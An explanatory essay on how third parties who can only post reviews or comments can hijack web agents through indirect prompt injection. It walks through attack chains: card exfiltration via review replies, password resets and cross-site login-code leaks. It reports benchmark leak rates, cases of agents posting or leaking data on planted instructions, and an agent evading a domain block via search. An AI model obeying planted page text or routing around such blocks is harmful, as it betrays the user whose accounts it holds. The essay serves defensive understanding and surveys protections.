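# Why an attacker who can only post on public websites can compromise a web agent

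## What is a web agent, and what does an attacker who can only post have?

A web agent is a language model that uses websites on a person's behalf. The user states a goal in ordinary language, such as booking a hotel in Paris for next weekend, and the agent opens pages, clicks and types until it reaches the goal or gets stuck. The model works out each step from the current page, whereas older browser automation runs a script that a programmer wrote beforehand. This makes the agent useful on sites its developers never prepared for, but it also means the text on a page helps determine what the agent does next.

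Many of those words come from people who don't work for the site's operator, such as shoppers who leave reviews, sellers who write their own listings, and advertisers who rent space. The security question is whether one of these people, with no other access, can make somebody else's agent serve the attacker's goals.

### The loop

The agent consists of a model, which chooses actions, and a *harness*, the ordinary code that shows the model the page and carries out those actions. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for agents that work from text. The harness numbers the elements of the page and passes the numbered text to the model. The model returns an action that includes an element's number, such as a click on element 1582, and the harness performs it. The harness then captures the changed page, and the cycle repeats. Researchers call this pattern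 ReAct because reasoning and acting alternate.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark for detecting attacks on web agents, write one round as a function:

aₜ = f(oₜ, pᵤ, pₛ, Hₜ)

Here f is the model and aₜ is the action it outputs at step t. The system prompt pₛ holds the developer's standing instructions, pᵤ is the user's task, and Hₜ is the list of earlier actions, which some agents leave out. The remaining input, oₜ, is the *observation*, the version of the page that the model receives. Since the observation comes from the website, anyone who can change the page can change this input. Given an altered observation o′ₜ, the model may output a different action a′ₜ, which leads to a different page and further steps. Liu and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants a user's Reddit account. The agent has to open the profile page and then submit a new email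 address, after which verification codes go to the attacker.

*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a ReAct agent does not decide its later actions until the observation arrives, so the model reads strangers' text just as it selects its next action.

The harness determines which actions an agent can take. *Prismata* (Villa and Tan, 2026) builds its defence on BrowserGym, a research environment that offers a fixed set of actions, such as clicking and filling in a field. None of these actions runs arbitrary JavaScript. *Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) describes agents with a wider range of actions, including running JavaScript, working across several tabs and, in some cases, opening files on the user's machine.

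### Forms of observation

A browser turns a page's code into a tree of elements (headings, buttons, blocks of text) called the *DOM*, for Document Object Model. An agent can read this tree as text. This lets it identify every button, form and link exactly, but it may miss anything that appears only in an image. It may also read things that no human visitor sees, because an element can be in the DOM without showing on the screen.

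Browsers also derive an *accessibility tree* from the DOM, a simplified version meant for screen readers and similar tools. Agents use it because it is much shorter than the DOM. Villa and Tan, for instance, analyse the DOM for detail and then give the model the accessibility tree. The tree leaves out some information. Iqbal notes that a hidden form field does not appear in it, even though the browser still submits that field with the form.

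The third form is a screenshot. The model receives a picture of the page and outputs the coordinates at which to click or type. In a common variant, the harness first draws a numbered box around each clickable element, so the model can give a number instead. A screenshot includes text inside images, so an attacker can place words in a picture as well as in a comment.

Many agents combine these views, and each added view gives an attacker another way to reach the agent. Some of the agents that Liu and colleagues describe run every image on the page through a separate captioning model and add the captions to the observation. One attack in their survey, VWA-Adv, makes small changes to a product photo so that its caption becomes an instruction. A poster rarely needs such an elaborate attack, though, because an ordinary visible comment appears in the DOM, the accessibility tree and the screenshot.

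### Where the agent runs

How much damage a misled agent can do depends largely on the browser it works in. Shapira and colleagues distinguish three deployments.

An agent that runs as an *extension in the user's own browser* has the most access. It can use the open tabs and every site where the user is already signed in, and with the right permissions it can reach local files too. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* announced the general release of one such extension, Claude in Chrome, whose side panel Anthropic describes as able to read, click, type, navigate and fill in forms on the current page. OpenAI also has an extension. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*, an October 2026 upgrade lets it read across open tabs and act on signed-in sites such as Gmail, LinkedIn or Salesforce, and its store listing shows about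 7 million users. Chrome grants such an extension broad powers over the browser, and OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* documentation explains that the narrower limits come from OpenAI's own confirmations, allowlists and blocklists. Browsers with a built-in agent, such as Perplexity's Comet, Dia and Google's Gemini in Chrome, pose the same problem whenever the user signs in to accounts there.

A *fresh browser on the user's machine* starts with no cookies or saved passwords. The user can still sign in during the task or hand over credentials, and Shapira and colleagues count the file system as within the program's reach because it runs locally. The browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app fits this pattern at least partly, since it keeps its state separate from the user's Chrome profile. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* recommends the Chrome extension instead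 for tasks that need an existing signed-in session. Developers who build their own agents can use frameworks such as Browser Use, which control an ordinary browser through automation software.

A *remote isolated browser* runs on a computer in a data centre and has no access to the user's files, tabs or saved passwords. ChatGPT's cloud browser works this way, and OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* states that it does not use any sign-in from the user's own device. This isolation protects the user's device better than it protects their accounts. Once the user signs in to a site through the cloud browser, the session persists for later tasks until it expires, so after some weeks the remote browser can be signed in to much the same accounts as the user's own browser. Shapira and colleagues saw the same persistence in Operator, an earlier OpenAI agent, and called it "semi-stateful". Changing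 the recovery address on a mail account does the same harm from a remote browser as from the user's own computer.

These products come and go quickly, so an experiment may have tested one that no longer exists. OpenAI launched its browser, ChatGPT Atlas, in October 2025 and shut it down on 9 August 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI ferme ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity Comet est au point mort* (2026) reported in July that Comet was losing momentum and that Dia had retreated to business customers. OpenAI's Chrome extension now does much of what Atlas did. Entrevue's *ChatGPT takes control of your Chrome tabs and abandons its own browser* (2026) adds that the extension also works in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. OpenAI's agent has therefore moved from a separate browser into the one where people already keep their accounts.

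### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection means getting a language model to follow instructions that override the ones it is supposed to follow. Early work assumed that the attacker was the user. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the term *indirect prompt injection* for attacks that place instructions in content a model will read while it works for someone else. They listed several carriers for these instructions, such as public websites, social media posts, emails and code repositories. They argued that retrieving outside text blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing that text can amount to running a stranger's program.

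Greshake and colleagues tried this on systems available at the time, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. Its sidebar in the Edge browser could read the page the user had open, and instructions on that page influenced the model even when the user could not see them. Bing Chat mostly produced text, so the attacks did harm mainly by changing what the user read. They expected greater harm from models that, like web agents, could also call other software with little oversight.

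### What the poster has and lacks

The attacker in question is a *third-party attacker*: someone who controls some content on a page but neither the site, the agent nor the user's device. Published threat models differ in detail and agree on most of the following. The attacker has:

- **A place to write.** This can be a user account, a seller's account on a marketplace, or a slot bought through an advertising network, on a site that the agent may visit.
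- **Free choice of content within that place.** The attacker picks the words and, where the site allows uploads, the images.
- **Repeated tries.** Villa and Tan allow for an attacker who adjusts the text over several rounds. If the agent is a commercial product, the attacker can also subscribe and rehearse.
- **A fair guess at the task.** Villa and Tan note that web tracking may reveal it. The page itself narrows the field, since an agent on the product page for a bow tie is probably shopping for one.

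The attacker lacks:

- **The agent's code**, and any view of the exchange between harness and model.
- **The model's weights**, unless the agent happens to run on a model whose developer has published them.
- **The system prompt.**
- **The user's task** as the user actually worded it.
- **The user's device**, with its files, passwords and browser sessions.
- **The site's server**, and with it the power to run code as the site. Villa and Tan assume that any script arriving with an advertisement stays inside a sealed-off frame.

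An attacker who can only post can reach the user's mail or money only through the agent, which has access to them. Iqbal builds this into his threat model by considering only attacks that the attacker's own content or scripts could not carry out without the agent. The long-standing computer security term for a program in the agent's position is a *confused deputy*, meaning one that holds legitimate authority and uses it for someone who has none.

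A malicious site owner can do far more than a malicious user. In Liu and colleagues' scheme, the owner, or an intruder who has taken over the site, can add pop-ups, insert invisible form fields or alter every pixel on the page, while a malicious user can only post text and upload images. Of the six published attacks they classify, VWA-Adv and WASP (which plants posts on Reddit and issues on the code-hosting site GitLab) need only a user account. EIA, Pop-up and WebInject need control of the site, and WebInject also needs the model's weights. Liu and colleagues classify the sixth, VPI, inconsistently, once under malicious users and once under site owners. A user could send VPI's emails and messages but couldn't add its pop-ups. High success rates for attacks that need control of the site are therefore weak evidence about what a commenter can do.

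Papers that propose defences generally assume that the site's owner is honest. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) give the fullest reasons in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. They argue that any security guarantee has to trust something, and that a malicious site is dangerous to visit with or without an agent. They also cite an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, and that most of these belong to established organisations with good reason to keep their own content clean. Even an honest owner's page can contain hostile content, though, because other parties supply some of what is on it. Iqbal cites measurements that found third parties on 92% of pages, and 66 of them on the median site among the top thousand. These papers also assume a strong attacker in other respects. Nikolić and colleagues, for example, suppose that once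 hostile text enters a model's input, the attacker controls the output completely.

The other common assumption is that nobody is watching the agent. Shapira and colleagues state explicitly that the user delegates the task and does not supervise it, and Liu and colleagues' formula has no term for a person who approves an action. Products do put some checks on the agent. OpenAI's cloud browser by default asks before it opens a new website, and it should ask again before a payment or a booking. In Anthropic's Cowork side panel, the default is automatic approval, under which, according to Anthropic, Claude goes ahead with actions it rates as lower-risk and stops at those that look unsafe. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* requires the user's explicit consent for changing permission settings and entering sensitive information, and prohibits purchases altogether. An experiment without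 such checks measures which actions an attacker can get the model to choose, but a product might still block some of them.

### Two meanings of "compromise"

Suppose a user asks an agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie from a shop, and an attacker has written one of the reviews. In Villa and Tan's version of this example, the review contains an instruction to post a reply with the user's credit card details. If the agent does so, it has undergone *control-flow hijacking*, meaning that it takes actions the user's task does not include. Chow and colleagues call this the most severe threat and compare it to arbitrary code execution, a software flaw that lets an intruder run any program. What the attacker can make the agent do depends on the agent's permissions.

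Now suppose the attacker sells bow ties, and the text persuades the agent to buy a counterfeit one. The agent searched, compared and paid as the user asked, but the result is still wrong. This is *outcome manipulation*, in which the agent takes only actions that are part of the task. It may not require an injected instruction, since a convincing fake review can be enough. Villa and Tan exclude fake reviews from their defence's scope, arguing that they are a moderation problem older than web agents. Chow and colleagues also exclude outcome manipulation.

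The exclusion is reasonable for a paper with a different target, but a user who receives a counterfeit has still lost the money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a related attack, *branch steering*, on agents that fix a complete plan with several branches before they look at the screen. Without changing the plan, the attacker deceives the part of the system that reads the screen so that the agent follows a branch the attacker prefers, which can lead to a malicious website.

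Chow and colleagues separate the two cases by asking whether untrusted content can add to or redefine the agent's workflow, or can only affect the values and choices within it. The answer depends on the task as much as on the attack. Posting a reply is a hijack if the user wanted a bow tie, but it is part of the job if the user asked the agent to answer customers. Chow and colleagues give an extreme example in which the user asks the agent to open the inbox, find the email from the boss and do whatever it says. This request makes someone else's text the source of the task, so no list of permitted actions based on the request alone could distinguish the boss's instructions from an impersonator's.

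## How does a posted comment become an action in the user's account?

In the bow-tie example from *Prismata*, by Villa and colleagues, Alice has asked her agent to order the best-reviewed bow tie on shopping.com, where she is logged in. Eve, who has an ordinary account on the same site, has reviewed one of the ties and included an instruction aimed at agents. One version of the instruction tells the agent to reply to the review with Alice's credit card details. Another tells it to reset Alice's password and also makes use of the site's direct messages.

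Eve gains something only if every step succeeds. She has to get the review published, the agent has to open the page, and her words have to remain when the page is converted into the model's observation. The model then has to act on them, the harness has to carry out the action, and the proceeds have to reach Eve. Shapira and colleagues divide the sequence into four stages, ending with the agent's action. The step after that, in which the proceeds reach Eve, should be treated separately because an agent can do damage in Alice's account without Eve receiving anything.

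### The product page as the model receives it

A harness that works from text might give the model something like this, with most of the page left out:

```
12  link     "Account settings"
13  link     "Messages"
31  heading  "Silk bow tie, navy"
32  text     "24 dollars, 4.8 stars, 212 reviews"
33  button   "Add to cart"
57  heading  "Customer reviews"
58  text     "Good fabric, and it keeps its shape. Tomas"
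59  text     "[Eve's review: praise for the tie, then an
              instruction to answer with the buyer's card details]"
60  button   "Reply"
```

The shop's developers wrote element 12, a link that opens a page, and Eve wrote element 59, text that does nothing when clicked. The browser distinguishes between them, but in the observation each is a number, an element type and a quoted string. Iqbal makes the same point about an advertisement and a site's own checkout button, which are "both just text" after conversion.

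The observation retains some clues. Element 59 comes after a heading about customer reviews, and its type is "text". A model can use these clues, and often does. But they are only more text in the model's input, and Eve can write misleading clues, such as a line in her review that reads like a notice from the shop.

### From the review form to the observation

Publishing the comment is the easy part. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) examines reviews that steer an agent towards a particular provider. It assumes an attacker who finds the platforms that agents consult and writes a few reviews in the usual format, each with a username, a date and a title. Eve has a different goal but starts the same way. The shop can stop her at this step by moderating reviews or accepting them only from buyers. A filter for crude commands may not be enough, because Shapira and colleagues worded their injections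 as helpful guidance on the user's task.

Next, the agent has to read the review. Alice asked for the *best-reviewed* tie, so reading reviews is part of the task and Eve doesn't have to lure the agent anywhere. *Voluntary Servitude* counts an application as exposed if it reads platforms where anyone can post, puts what it finds into the model's context as evidence, and turns the model's selection into a recommendation or an action. Alice's agent does all three. The attack fails if Eve's review is on a later page that the agent never opens, or if the agent ranks the ties by star rating alone.

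Eve's instruction must then still be present after the page is converted into the agent's input. Because she can only post on the site, she controls the visible text of her review, perhaps some formatting such as bold type or line breaks, and any photos the shop lets her upload. She normally can't hide elements or run scripts, as the site's owner could, so a human shopper who scrolls down will see her instruction and may report it.

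Shops have long sanitised whatever visitors submit to stop them from posting code, which means removing or disabling anything the browser would run. Iqbal points out that a plain-text injection passes this check because it contains no code. Eve's sentence therefore gets through unchanged even when the sanitiser works correctly.

Only an agent that looks at images can read the words inside one of Eve's photos. *MIRAGE* (2026) describes a subtler attack in which a merchant or advertiser controls one image region on an otherwise untouched page and fills it with visual content optimised to redirect the agent's next action. Computing that content requires full access to the model's gradients, which measure how each change to the input changes the output. An attacker could realistically have this access for a model with published weights, but Eve would not have it for a closed commercial product.

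The harness could stop the attack at this point by leaving reviews out of the observation. Many errands would be unaffected, but Alice's request depends on reviews. Nikolić and colleagues define untrusted content as anything the page's owner cannot vouch for, which covers reviews and any listings the owner imports from elsewhere. On a shopping site, that includes much of what the agent needs to read.

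### Why the model may follow a stranger's instruction

The harness joins the system prompt, Alice's request, the earlier actions and the observation into one sequence of *tokens*, the word fragments that a language model works with. Given a sequence x₁, …, xₙ, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ)

Software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the input and runs the model again. It repeats this until the tokens form an action such as click(33). The formula has no term for who wrote each token. Alice's request and Eve's review are both part of x₁, …, xₙ, and either can raise or lower the probability of any action.

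Developers use tags to help the model distinguish instructions from outside content. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which special tags divide the sequence into roles such as system, user and tool. Web pages arrive under the tool tag, which is meant to mark outside content that the model should use but never obey. Developers then train the model to give the system prompt priority over the user, and the user priority over tools. This makes the model less likely to follow instructions in Eve's comment, but it creates only a preference. The tags are tokens like any others, and no separate component checks where an instruction came from before the model acts on it.

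SQL injection is a similar problem that software engineers have faced before. Programs give commands to databases in a language called SQL. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can get the database to run it. *Parameterised queries* reliably prevent this. The program sends the command with gaps in it and supplies the visitor's input separately, so the database treats the input as a value to store or look up, whatever it contains.

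In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that it is dangerous to expect an equivalent cure for prompt injection, which may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. A database engine processes commands and values differently, so engineers can enforce the difference. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no such difference to enforce. Training a model to prioritise instructions, or marking which part of a prompt is data, tries to impose a distinction that the underlying system lacks. David C's conclusion is a judgement about current models, and the post does not claim to prove that no future design could do better.

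Some researchers have tried to make models distinguish instructions from data. Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to measure how well models do this in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* Their test places an unrelated instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of a prompt, and a model scores well if it follows the instruction only in the first case. None of the models they tested, all now old, separated the two well. Rewording the prompt or training the models further either helped little or made them less useful.

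A year later, *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) changed the model itself. An ordinary model converts each token x into a list of numbers E(x), called an embedding, and uses the same list whoever wrote the token. ASIDE keeps E(x) for instructions and uses R·E(x) for data, where R is a fixed rotation, so the same token is represented differently in each role from the first layer onwards. Small open models with this change resisted injections better than ordinary ones, but they still followed some.

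Even perfect separation of this kind would solve only part of Alice's problem. ASIDE needs the surrounding software to specify which tokens are data, and a web agent's software would naturally specify the whole page. ASIDE would then apply the rotation to both Eve's review and the "Add to cart" button. The agent could distinguish both from Alice's instructions, but it would still have to use the page's text to decide what to click, and it would have no new way to tell the shop's text from Eve's.

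Ye and colleagues studied how models identify the source of a piece of text. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on identical web text placed under different role tags. Because only the tag varied, the probes could learn only how each tag affects that activity. The researchers then placed text that real users had written in 200 conversations under the tool tag. The probes gave a probability of 76 to 88% that it was user text and never more than 20% that it was tool output, so in these models the style of the text had more influence than its tag.

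The probes' ratings also tracked how often attacks succeeded. In 1,000 trials, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained an injected command to upload a private file. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. The attack worked 2% of the time when the probes rated the command least like user text, and 70% of the time when they rated it most like user text. The probe results come from four open models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger commercial models may distinguish between the roles more clearly.

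Training clearly helps models resist injected commands. In another of their experiments, standard injected commands failed at least 98% of the time on every model except one. Ye and colleagues attribute such resistance to memory of familiar attack patterns, and they argue that a model that only recognises known attacks will be weak against new wording. If they are right, Eve's best approach is to keep rewriting her review.

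The attacker may also need only a low success rate, because a single review reaches every agent that visits the page. If 500 agents read the review and each independently has a 1% chance of following its instruction, the chance that at least one complies is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

### What the harness lets through

If the model complies in the card version, it outputs click(60) to open the reply form, then an action that types the card number into the box, then another click to submit. A harness that checks only whether each action is valid and its element exists will execute all three. Villa and colleagues note that the same click command might complete Alice's purchase, reply to Eve or open an advertisement. The command contains only a number, and its meaning depends on the site.

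The shop's server also can't distinguish the agent's reply from one Alice typed, because both arrive from her signed-in session. Iqbal describes how browsers require a user's click before a site can open a pop-up, and the user's permission before it can use the camera. These checks depend on a person being present, but an agent can supply the click.

The attack fails at this step if the harness refuses actions outside the task or asks Alice first. Whether it asks can depend on how she phrases her request. Shapira and colleagues planted an instruction in a comment on their own test site and had OpenAI's Operator summarise the page from a logged-in account. When the user asked Operator to handle the job "end-to-end" while they went for coffee, it posted an embarrassing comment without asking. Operator was much harder to manipulate into posting without confirmation when the request left out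 that phrase.

The site can also require its own check. In the password version, the agent has to go through element 12 to reach the settings page. If the shop asks for the current password there, an agent that doesn't have it can't continue.

### The confused deputy

Eve's review cannot itself open the settings page or send a message, but Alice's agent can do both, and it does so on Eve's behalf. This makes the agent a confused deputy. Eve doesn't need to break into Alice's account, steal credentials, or find a flaw in the shop's code.

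Under Iqbal's condition, Eve needs the agent only for goals she can't achieve by posting. She can post a false claim about the tie for other shoppers to read, but she can't get Alice's card number that way, so for that she needs the agent as a deputy.

Whether the condition is met depends on the attacker. Someone whose script runs as part of the shop's page can already read that page and act on it without an agent. A payment provider has less access. In one of Iqbal's examples, the provider's card form sits in a frame that the browser isolates from the rest of the checkout page, so the provider can run code inside the frame but can't see what Alice is buying. The provider adds an off-screen field whose placeholder text asks for the names of the items in the cart. The agent can read both the frame and the rest of the page, so if it fills in the field, the provider learns what Alice is buying.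 A poster like Eve usually can't create a form field, so she has to direct the agent to controls that the site already provides.

Engineers can often repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" because he thinks nobody can remove the weakness from the model itself. He recommends limiting the damage with ordinary code that restricts what the system may do, and planning as though the attacker had direct access to every tool the model can use. He also says that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level, a rule he takes from a public discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista.

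Applying that rule directly would prevent Alice's agent from completing the bow-tie task. Alice wants the agent to read the reviews and then buy the tie, but after reading Eve's review it would have only Eve's privileges and could no longer buy anything from Alice's account. A designer could instead split the work between separate components or limit the purchase in some other way.

### How the gain gets back to Eve

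In the card version, the agent posts the card number as a reply under Eve's review, where she reads it. She doesn't need her own server, and the agent never leaves shopping.com. Villa and colleagues stress that direct messages, reviews and account settings can all carry an attack this way, because the site built them to pass information between users or change what others may do. Confining the agent to a single site therefore doesn't stop it from sending data to an attacker if strangers can communicate there.

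Eve could instead try to send the agent to an address she controls, with the stolen information attached to the request. Whether that works depends partly on the harness. The standard set of actions in Villa and colleagues' experiments has no command for opening an arbitrary address, so an agent limited to those actions would need a link to click. For such an agent, a shop could block this route by stripping links from reviews, but the reply button would still be there.

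The attacker may still not get Alice's card number through the reply. The agent can't post the full number if the shop displays only the last four digits of a saved card and Alice didn't include it in her request. The shop might also hold replies for moderation or block strings that look like card numbers.

In the password version, resetting Alice's password does not by itself give Eve access. Eve also needs to know the new password and Alice's login name, which is why the attack uses direct messages. If the shop sends a reset link to Alice's email address, Eve gets nothing unless the agent can also open that inbox.

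Some attackers don't need the agent to send anything back to them. The comment that Operator posted did its harm by appearing under the user's name, which would have been enough for a vandal. If the agent buys a dishonest seller's goods, the seller is paid through the shop's ordinary payment system.

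## Why do the boundaries between websites not stop it?

Eve's review broke none of the rules that Alice's browser enforces. Those rules normally prevent a script on a malicious page from reading Alice's mail in another tab, and they normally prevent a script pasted into a product review from running. They restrict code and leave other decisions to the person using the browser. An agent is neither a script on a page nor a person, so most of these rules don't restrict what it does.

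Two variants of Eve's attack show where a boundary between sites helps. In the *mail attack*, Eve writes a review on shopping.com with an instruction to open Alice's webmail, on a different site, and post a login code from it. In the *delete attack*, Alice moderates a forum, and Eve writes a comment there with an instruction to press the "delete" button beside somebody else's post.

### The same-origin policy

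Browsers separate websites by *origin*. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, write the origin of a page w as

o(w) = (scheme(w), host(w), port(w))

A page served over http from www.example.com on port 80 has the same origin as another page in the same folder, but changing http to https, dropping the "www" or using port 8080 gives a different origin. Under the *same-origin policy*, the browser lets a script on page wₖ read data from page wₛ only if their origins match, that is, if o(wₖ) = o(wₛ). Chrome reinforces this policy with *site isolation*, which runs different sites in separate operating-system processes, so that a page that exploits a browser bug still has trouble reaching another site's data.

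The policy restricts scripts, so Alice can still copy a line from her mail and paste it into a forum. Wang and colleagues don't count that as a violation, because she knowingly chose to make the transfer. The design assumes that only scripts and people move data between sites, and that the browser needs to check only the scripts.

A web agent is software that uses the browser as a person would. It reads a page on one site, keeps what it read in its history, and then types on another site. No script has tried to read another origin's data, so the browser does not intervene. In the mail attack, the agent itself carries the login code from the webmail site to the shop.

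Wang and colleagues built a benchmark, SOPBench, to measure how often agents do this. In each run, the user first gave the agent an ordinary task on a page with private data, such as a bank or pharmacy account, and then another ordinary task, such as replying to a post, on a page from a different origin. The second page contained injected text with instructions to reveal the private data. The researchers used imitations of real sites for most of the tests and counted a violation only if the agent wrote out exactly the requested data.

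BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, leaked data from private pages to an imitation Reddit page in 3 to 42% of runs with GPT-5.4, depending on the kind of private page. The researchers then had one model repeatedly rewrite the injected text and another score each version by how well it worked in a full browsing run. With the rewritten text, the agent leaked data in 31 to 73% of runs. On an imitation Google Form, it leaked data in every run for nine of the ten kinds of private page, even without the rewriting. But the attacker owns the form, and people expect a form to ask for information, so this result is weak evidence about attackers who can only post comments.

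The researchers had to test commercial browsers by hand and made only three runs for each pair of sites. ChatGPT Atlas, which OpenAI has since withdrawn, leaked in 70 of 120 runs on the imitation X, Discord, GitHub and Reddit pages, although the same-origin policy was in force throughout. When the researchers removed the injected text, they saw no leaks between pages the agent visited one after the other.

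The browser maker Brave showed that a Reddit comment could make Comet leak a login code. Iqbal quotes Brave as calling the policy "effectively useless" once an agent follows instructions on a page. That is true of the agent's own actions, but the policy still blocks the scripts it blocked before, and Eve's attack would be much easier without it.

### Cross-site scripting and cross-site prompting

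In *cross-site scripting*, an attacker gets a script into a page on somebody else's site. Suppose Eve's review contained a script and the shop published it unchanged. Alice's browser would run it as part of shopping.com, so the script would pass the same-origin check. It could then read the page and send the contents to Eve's server.

Villa and Tan call the agent version *cross-site prompting*, and Eve's review is an example of it. Injected text can affect more sites than a script can, because a script running as shopping.com has authority only over shopping.com, while an agent may also have access to Alice's mail and bank. Injected text is less reliable, though, because a model follows an injected instruction only some of the time, whereas a browser runs a script every time.

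Eve's plain-text review got through the kind of sanitiser that is most sites' main defence against cross-site scripting. Sanitisers can remove scripts because browsers recognise code by fixed rules of syntax. No comparable rules identify the sentences that a language model might act on, since an instruction to an agent can look like advice to a shopper. Villa and Tan conclude that a filter could provably stop these attacks only by censoring all content.

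Even a well-understood remedy takes a long time to work across the web. Sanitising is the remedy for cross-site scripting, but Iqbal points out that cross-site scripting has still been in the top two of MITRE's annual list of the most dangerous software weaknesses every year since 2020. Cross-site prompting doesn't yet have a remedy as dependable as sanitising.

*Content Security Policy* is a second defence against malicious scripts. The site sends the browser a list of the places from which a page may load scripts and other resources. If a script gets past the sanitiser, the browser can still block it because the list doesn't allow it. Eve's comment doesn't load anything, so there is nothing to block. When the agent replies to her, the shop's own code sends the reply to the shop's own server. The policy has to allow this so that people can post replies.

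Advertisements often contain code that has to run, so a sanitiser can't remove it. Sites put such content in a *sandboxed frame*, a separate document within the page whose code can't touch the rest. The site can also decide whether the frame may open pop-ups or start downloads. Villa and Tan cite Google's AdSense advertising service as an example. But these restrictions apply to the advertisement's code. If the harness copies the advertisement's text into the observation, the model receives it together with the shop's text, whatever the frame's permissions.

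Wang and colleagues found that data could leave a frame even without an attacker. They put a private page from one origin in a frame on a page from another, then gave BrowserOS harmless requests, such as summarising the whole page in a text box. The agent copied the framed data into the outer page in every run, with all three models. A person might have noticed that the summary included private information. The request didn't mention the frame, and the agent treated everything visible as part of the page.

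### Checks that presume a person

Some protections rely on the user to click or notice something. An agent can supply the click, as it can for a pop-up. Iqbal includes the address bar among these protections. It lets a careful user notice when the wrong site is open, but nobody may be looking at it while an agent works.

A permission can also stay in effect after the occasion for which the user gave it. Shapira and colleagues describe an attack on agents that run as extensions in the user's own browser. The user has already allowed a video-meeting site to use the camera and microphone. The attacker uses injected text to get the agent to start or join a meeting there, and the browser supplies sound and video without asking the user again. Asking only one time was reasonable when only the user could decide to join a meeting.

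### Content from other companies

Iqbal's figures for third parties (92% of pages, and a median of 66 on the top thousand sites) come from the *Third Parties* chapter of the 2024 Web Almanac, a survey based on large crawls of the web. The median for the top million sites is 27. The survey defines a third party as a domain other than the site's own that supplies part of a page, and counts only domains whose resources appear on at least 50 pages in the crawl.

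The 2025 edition of the Web Almanac's *Third Parties* still found third parties on at least 90% of pages. The median number of third-party domains fell significantly at every level of site popularity, but pages may not contain less outside material. Companies increasingly route their services through the site's own domain, where the survey can't detect them. The crawler also doesn't scroll, so it misses content that loads only when a visitor scrolls to it. Requests to third parties rose. On the top thousand sites, the desktop median rose by 15, to 129 per page.

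These numbers cover companies with their own servers, such as advertising networks and analytics firms. They don't cover people like Eve, because the survey counts anything from the site's own domain as first-party content, and reviews and comments usually arrive that way. A forum could have no third parties by this measure and still consist almost entirely of strangers' writing. In addition, many third-party requests fetch scripts or images that give an agent no text to read.

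A site's owner is unlikely to have reviewed everything on a page, because third parties often bring in further third parties. In 2025 the median chain was three links long. The browser's records also don't fully identify who supplied each part of a page. When an advertiser's script writes into a shop's page, the browser assigns the result to the shop's origin. In Iqbal's measurements, this hid the source of more than half of all third-party elements.

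### Keeping the agent away from other sites

One response is to apply site boundaries to the agent as well as to scripts. In December 2025, Google described how Chrome would do this. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, explains that confining an agent to one origin would make many tasks impossible, such as collecting ingredients from a recipe site and filling a cart at a grocer's. Chrome's design gives each task its own *Agent Origin Sets*, one read-only and one read-writable. The agent may read pages from origins in either set, but may click and type only on those in the read-writable set. If a page contains a frame from an origin outside both sets, the browser withholds the frame's content from the model.

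A separate gating function determines which origins are relevant. It doesn't receive untrusted web content, so Eve can't use her review to make it treat webmail as relevant to buying a bow tie. If the gate works as intended, the mail attack fails when the agent tries to open the mail site. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known, public addresses, because an attacker could otherwise have the agent put stolen data in the address. The user must also confirm before the agent opens certain sensitive sites, such as banks, or signs in with a password saved in Google's password manager.

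Google's first implementation was simpler and tracked only the read-writable set. Parker expected to adjust the gating after seeing how it affected users' tasks, and he gives no figures for how often attacks get through. Nikolić and colleagues (July 2026) and Iqbal (later that year) describe Chrome as hiding unrelated frames from the model, but they rely on Parker's post rather than their own tests, so their descriptions don't establish how much of the design Google has since implemented.

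An origin set offers less protection when the task involves both sites. *ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to read a shopping list in Gmail and add the items to an Amazon cart. The agent needs to read the mail and write to the shop, so the sets must permit both. An attacker could then post a product review that instructs the agent to copy a different email into a reply.

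Wang and colleagues' defence, *SOPGuard*, monitors this kind of transfer. It labels each piece of data with its origin and carries the label over to anything the model produces from that data. Before the agent writes on a page, SOPGuard compares the data's labels with the page's origin. If they differ, it stops the action and prompts the user. The researchers added it to BrowserOS in 2026, where it reduced the violation rate on their benchmark to zero and increased the running time by about 2 to 6%. In the Gmail example, however, the user would be warned about the shopping list as well as the stolen email, and would have to notice the difference.

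A simpler protection is to give the agent a browser in which Alice isn't signed in to her mail. Fresh local browsers and isolated remote ones typically start this way. In such a *logged-out* session, an agent that follows Eve's instruction gets no further than the login page, though it can still reveal whatever Alice wrote in her request. Many tasks also need an account, and the protection ends once Alice signs in to her mail through the agent's browser. An extension that works across her signed-in tabs, such as OpenAI's, doesn't provide this protection.

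A *domain allow-list* limits an agent to approved sites. It has to block every route to other sites. Meng and colleagues tried to keep an agent built with Browser Use off the forum Hacker News by blocking the agent's command for opening that address. The agent searched for the forum on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. They therefore recommend checking the requests the browser sends, whichever action produced them. An allow-list enforced this way would block the mail attack if webmail wasn't on the list.

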